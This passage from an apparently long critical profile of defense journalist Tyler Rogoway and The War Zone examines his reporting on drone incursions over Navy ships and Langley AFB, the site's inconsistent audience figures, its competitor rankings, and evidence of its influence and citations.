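But he had no captured drone, identified launch ship or intercepted signal. He acknowledged that some older UFO cases might have other explanations, and that the Pentagon might be keeping quiet because it used the same methods abroad. The headline left out these reservations. Within days, CleanTechnica (2021) went further and said it was "fairly easy" to identify many UFOs as cheap drones, probably Chinese or Russian. The EurAsian Times also covered the theory.

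Task & Purpose quoted an objection from James Poss, a retired Air Force general who had held a senior intelligence post. He said a drone flying from Russia or China to the East Coast would have to be at least as big as an MQ-9 Reaper, and its data link would be detectable. This is a strong argument against a flight across an ocean, but it doesn't apply to Rogoway's version, in which a nearby ship launches small drones on preprogrammed routes that need no data link.

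The Pentagon's first public report on UFOs, in June 2021, resolved only one of its 144 cases with high confidence. An analyst writing in Scientific American shared Rogoway's worry that officials had dismissed foreign surveillance as UFOs, and criticized the poor record of the small office responsible. Rogoway had proposed replacing that office with a properly funded center that could access classified data from every military service.

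In later statements, officials tended to doubt that foreign states were behind the drones, but they did not rule it out. Garamone's *Reports of Drone Incursions Taken Seriously, DOD Spokesman Says* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said that about 8,500 drones were flying over the United States on any given day, and that most were recreational or commercial but some might be malign. According to CSIS's *Why Are There So Many Unexplained Drones Flying Over the United States?*, defense officials did not think a foreign adversary had sent the drones people reported across New Jersey in December 2024. That judgment did not cover the 2019 incidents involving destroyers.

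Rogoway's general warning about drones has held up better than his attribution. He wrote that "the next 9/11" would come from swarms of cheap drones. That has not happened, but by September 2025 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Small Drones, Big Problems* was treating small drones as a significant threat to people and infrastructure in the United States. In *Who Is Operating the Mystery Drones Plaguing the U.S. Military?*, the former Pentagon intelligence official Christopher Mellon credited Rogoway and Trevithick with first identifying the pattern of flights over restricted military airspace. He added that their work owed a great deal to records requests by the researcher Douglas Johnson. In his May 2026 letter, Rogoway took credit for "spearheading the conversation" about cheap drones and did not mention Russia or China. Apparently, no one has publicly explained who operated the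 drones off California.

### Drones over Langley

Trevithick and Rogoway (2024), in *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks*, reported on March 15 that drones had repeatedly entered the airspace of Langley Air Force Base in Virginia the previous December. The base is home to F-22 stealth fighters that help defend Washington. Altman contributed to the article.

The work had begun three months earlier, when aircraft spotters noticed flight tracks of what looked like F-16s patrolling over southeastern Virginia around December 12, with refueling tankers. A week later they noticed a NASA research jet circling Langley. NASA's public calendar listed the jet's task on December 18 and 19 as "Imagery Support". The War Zone questioned NASA, the FBI and the military command responsible for North America. In January NASA replied that the jet had come east to film a returning SpaceX capsule and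 had "provided additional imaging support in Virginia".

None of this proved that there had been any drones, but officials later confirmed that there had. On March 14, General Gregory Guillot, the new head of the North American command, told a Senate committee that he hadn't been prepared for the number of incursions and was making Langley the centerpiece of a 90-day review. The next day the base told The War Zone that it had first seen drones on the evening of December 6, that their number and size had varied, and that none had appeared hostile.

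Guillot seems to have made the first public acknowledgment, in a passing remark that the site then developed into a documented story. Task & Purpose, which belonged to the same company, later credited the site with the original report in *Drones swarmed a military base for days*, as did the unaffiliated Virginia public broadcaster WHRO (2024).

The incursions drew national attention seven months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* published its own investigation. According to DroneXL's (2024) summary of it, the flights lasted 17 days, and General Mark Kelly watched drones about 20 feet long fly at more than 100 miles an hour, with smaller quadcopters around them. On October 15 the Pentagon confirmed the incursions again and said it was still trying to find out who had controlled the drones. Hobbyists might have flown them, according to Task & Purpose, although Kelly's description makes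 that harder to believe.

In their Langley report, Trevithick and Rogoway did not name a culprit, and they wrote that at least some drone activity of this kind "often appears to be innocuous". The report has needed little correction partly because of this restraint, which is its main difference from the 2021 article.

They were more confident about the danger. They quoted a warning from a 2017 War Zone article that a single swarm could destroy a whole squadron of F-22s parked close together, and they expected the threat to grow as small drones became more autonomous. Ukraine carried out a similar attack in June 2025, when it used small drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to destroy bombers parked at air bases. The War Zone has reported that officials were considering nets to protect the F-22s at Langley.

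## Audience, media appearances and standing

The War Zone's drone coverage drew attention from people who don't normally read defense websites. Rogoway and his employer have also made large claims about the site's regular audience, but their figures are inconsistent.

### Page views, visits and readers

A page view is a single load of a page. Semrush, a marketing software company that estimates web traffic, distinguishes total visits from unique visits, which exclude repeats. Unique visits come closest to a count of readers, although someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may count twice. A reader who opens the homepage and two articles every weekday for four weeks accounts for 20 visits and 60 page views.

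Rogoway measured TWZ's audience in page views when he wrote to readers in 2021 and 2026 (TWZ, 2021; TWZ, 2026), while the company used the number of people in its announcements (TWZ, 2024; TWZ, 2026).

| Date | Source | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rogoway's letter | "well over" 100 million expected that year, or at least 8.3 million a month | Page views |
| February 2024 | Company release | Nearly 8 million a month | Visitors |
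| May 2026 | Company release | About 8 million a month | Readers |
| May 2026 | Rogoway's letter | About 8 million a month, with peaks of 16 million | Page views |

The last two figures appeared on the same day, and Rogoway's letter linked to the company's release. Eight million page views from eight million readers would be one page per reader per month, which is very unlikely given Rogoway's own description of his audience. He wrote that about half the traffic comes from people who type in the address or use a bookmark, and so land on the homepage. If they opened only one page a month, they would see only the headlines and never read an article.

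Outside estimates also suggest that the number of readers is much lower. *Top 10 twz.com Competitors* (2026), by the web traffic estimation company Similarweb, put the site's average at 2.12 pages per visit in April 2026. At that rate, eight million page views would come from about 3.8 million visits. Similarweb's *Top 10 twz.com Wettbewerber* (2026) gave an estimate of 2.49 pages for May, which would mean about 3.2 million visits.

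Many of those visits must be repeat visits, since Rogoway says his readers are unusually loyal. If half of the 3.8 million visits came from regular readers who each visited ten times a month, and everyone else visited once, the site would have about 2.1 million readers, 190,000 of them regulars. The ten visits are a guess, but any realistic number gives a total far below eight million.

The simplest explanation is that someone at the company counted page views as readers, perhaps as early as 2024. The company might instead have included people who saw the site's work on social media or in newsletters, but it did not say so, and in 2024 it used the word "visitors". The 2026 release also used a more precise term, "unique visitors", for the combined audience of Recurrent's titles, more than 30 million a month.

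Page views also seem to have changed little in five years. Rogoway expected more than 8.3 million a month in 2021 and reported about eight million in 2026, when he wrote that the site was "growing faster than ever". The growth he described may have been in the most recent months, and an unusually busy year could have raised the 2021 figure. He also wrote in 2026 that he had "never gloated publicly" about the audience, although he had given readers the 100 million figure in 2021.

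### The claim to be the most-read site

According to his TWZ biography, Rogoway runs "the most read defense technology website on earth". He was a little more careful in his anniversary letter, where he wrote that he did not know of a larger site in the category, adding "not even close really".

Similarweb's rankings give this some support. In April 2026, it estimated that The War Zone was the 7,789th most popular website in the world, ahead of all ten sites it listed as similar. The next highest were Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, at 10,675, and 19FortyFive, an American defense and foreign-policy site, at 12,357. Two of the main trade publications ranked far lower, Breaking Defense at 34,325 and *Defense News* at 45,650.

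By May The War Zone's rank had slipped to 10,705, but it was still ahead of the ten competitors listed that month, which no longer included Militarnyi or 19FortyFive. It also outranked its former host, The Drive, at 17,757. Six of the seven competitors that appeared on both lists fell too. Rogoway wrote that traffic depends on "what is going on in the world", and the war with Iran had probably drawn extra readers to military news in April.

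Similarweb also estimated that visitors stayed longer and opened more pages at The War Zone than at any of the ten listed competitors in both months. The average visit lasted 2 minutes 44 seconds in April, when only one competitor averaged more than two minutes. These estimates fit Rogoway's description of an engaged audience. They do not confirm that half of the traffic goes straight to the homepage, because Similarweb's public summary does not break down visits by source.

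Semrush's *Top 5 twz.com Alternatives & Competitors* (2026) estimates that 19FortyFive had 6.84 million visits in February, nearly twice what Rogoway's page views imply for The War Zone. It puts Breaking Defense at about 876,000, roughly a quarter of The War Zone's implied total. Rogoway's site therefore probably has a much larger audience than some of the established trade press, but his claim of "not even close" is hard to defend if Semrush is right about 19FortyFive.

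The two companies' estimates can also differ widely. Semrush estimated that 77 percent of visits to The Aviationist in February ended after one page, while Similarweb put the figure at 47 percent in April. Readers' habits probably didn't change enough in two months to explain the gap. Recurrent could settle part of the question by connecting The War Zone's Google Analytics account to Similarweb, which invites site owners to verify their figures that way.

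The words "on earth" are the weakest part of the claim. Exploding Topics' *Most Popular Aerospace and Defense Websites in the World of October 2025* (2025), which uses Semrush data, listed the Russian site Topwar with 16.1 million visits and the Spanish-language Defensa.com with 10.5 million. Both figures are far above any reasonable estimate for The War Zone. Rogoway could reply that these are not defense technology sites in his sense, but then the claim depends on how narrowly he defines the category.

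The War Zone is missing from that top 20, but its absence is probably a poor measure of its size. Its 3.2 to 3.8 million visits would have placed it twelfth or thirteenth, so Semrush may have filed it under another subject. 19FortyFive is missing too, although Semrush gave it millions of visits four months later. Zoom Earth, a site for weather maps and satellite images, leads the category, which also includes SpaceX.

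Audience size is also an imperfect guide to influence. *Defense News* describes its readers as "senior military and industry decision-makers", and a few thousand of them could influence a weapons program more than a million hobbyists. Rogoway's audience figures are better evidence that he achieved his original aim of interesting people outside the industry.

The comment section is another sign of reader loyalty. Rogoway wrote that Bunker Talk, the site's weekend open discussion, averages well over 4,000 comments each time. That is a lot for a specialist publication, although a few hundred frequent commenters could produce that many.

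### Print, television and radio

In the 2014 Jalopnik post that introduced Foxtrot Alpha, Rogoway said that his work had appeared in *Rolling Stone*, that he had been a "key source" for the PBS science program *Nova*, and that he regularly discussed defense and military history on talk radio. Michael Hastings did quote him in *Rolling Stone* in April 2012, about the drone lost in Iran.

The "Nova" credit is plausible but harder to confirm. The most likely match is NOVA's *Rise of the Drones*, an episode about uncrewed aircraft, first broadcast on January 23, 2013. Drones were one of Rogoway's main subjects at Aviationintel, and the date falls between the *Rolling Stone* article and his Jalopnik post. PBS's description of the episode doesn't name him, but a "key source" may have helped the producers with research without appearing on screen.

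He did not name the radio programs or say when he was on them. In a list of personal facts in the same post, he wrote that people most often asked him to do stand-up comedy and "to explain what I think happened after horrible plane crashes". The *Rolling Stone* quotation was one such explanation.

Rogoway's dated media appearances after 2014 are difficult to trace, and his current biography doesn't list any. It names CNN, Fox News and "60 Minutes" among the outlets that have "cited" his work, but a broadcaster can cite an article without interviewing its author. He may well have given interviews that he didn't think worth listing, but there is little evidence of what he has argued on the air or how he has answered skeptical interviewers.

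Rogoway has not done much broadcasting through his own site either. He asked readers in 2021 whether they wanted a podcast, but did not mention one in his plans for 2026. He oversees the YouTube channel, according to his biography, while Jamie Hunter leads the video work. Rogoway is therefore known mainly for his writing.

### Citations and attention in Congress

The biography also lists *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the trade press and "numerous Pentagon and Congressional briefings and documents" among those that have cited Rogoway. It identifies no specific article, briefing or document, so readers cannot tell whether officials relied on his reporting or only included it in a collection of news clippings.

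In January 2016 the CIA released an April 2012 email that reproduced the whole *Rolling Stone* article, including Rogoway's quotation. His words are in the agency's released files only because someone forwarded a magazine article. The 2018 republication of his F-15X article by the Defense Department information center is much better evidence of his standing, since the center's staff chose his work and presented it to their own readers.

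Scholars have also used the site's reporting. *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025), a paper on the scientific study of UFOs, appears to cite The War Zone's 2021 story about drones around Navy destroyers off California, alongside articles from *Popular Mechanics* and Politico and a report from the Director of National Intelligence. The paper seems to use the story as a record of the incident, which does not require accepting Rogoway's theory about who sent the drones. Because several people contributed to the site's work on the case, the citation is little evidence of Rogoway's own standing among scholars.

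In its 2026 release, Recurrent said The War Zone's years of reporting on drones had "contributed deeply to broader public and congressional attention" and that the site's reporting "drives the conversation" in places including congressional hearings and Pentagon briefing rooms. The first claim is fairly modest, because many things can contribute to public attention. The second would need evidence from the hearings themselves, such as a senator quoting an article, and the release contains none.

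General Guillot told senators about the Langley incursions a day before The War Zone published its report, so the article cannot have prompted his testimony. The site's earlier questions to his command might have made officials more willing to discuss Langley, but Guillot's review of the incursions gave him enough reason to mention them.

The case for earlier influence is stronger. Mellon, an informed outsider, praised Rogoway and Trevithick for spotting the pattern of drone flights, which supports the idea that the site helped officials and the public see separate incidents as one problem. His praise doesn't show that any member of Congress acted because of an article. Footnotes in reports by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background studies for lawmakers, would be firmer evidence that the site's work had reached them. But an analyst might have cited the site only because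 they needed a public source for something officials could not discuss.

### Criticism

Retired general James Poss's objection to the foreign-drone theory is compatible with Mellon's praise, since Rogoway could be right that the incidents were connected but wrong about who was responsible. Neither man assessed Rogoway's accuracy over his whole career, and how other defense journalists rate it is an open question.

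The War Zone prints contact details at the bottom of every article, and in 2021 Rogoway asked readers what they did not like. His most loyal readers are the most likely to reply, so their feedback is a poor substitute for criticism from a rival or an independent expert.

Rogoway has written less carefully about The War Zone than he did about the blurry shape at Area 51. In his anniversary letter, he wrote that "no site on earth" covers military technology and strategy in the air, at sea, on land and in space and also ties them all to geopolitics. He didn't explain why *Defense News*, which covers the politics, business and technology of defense worldwide, should not count.
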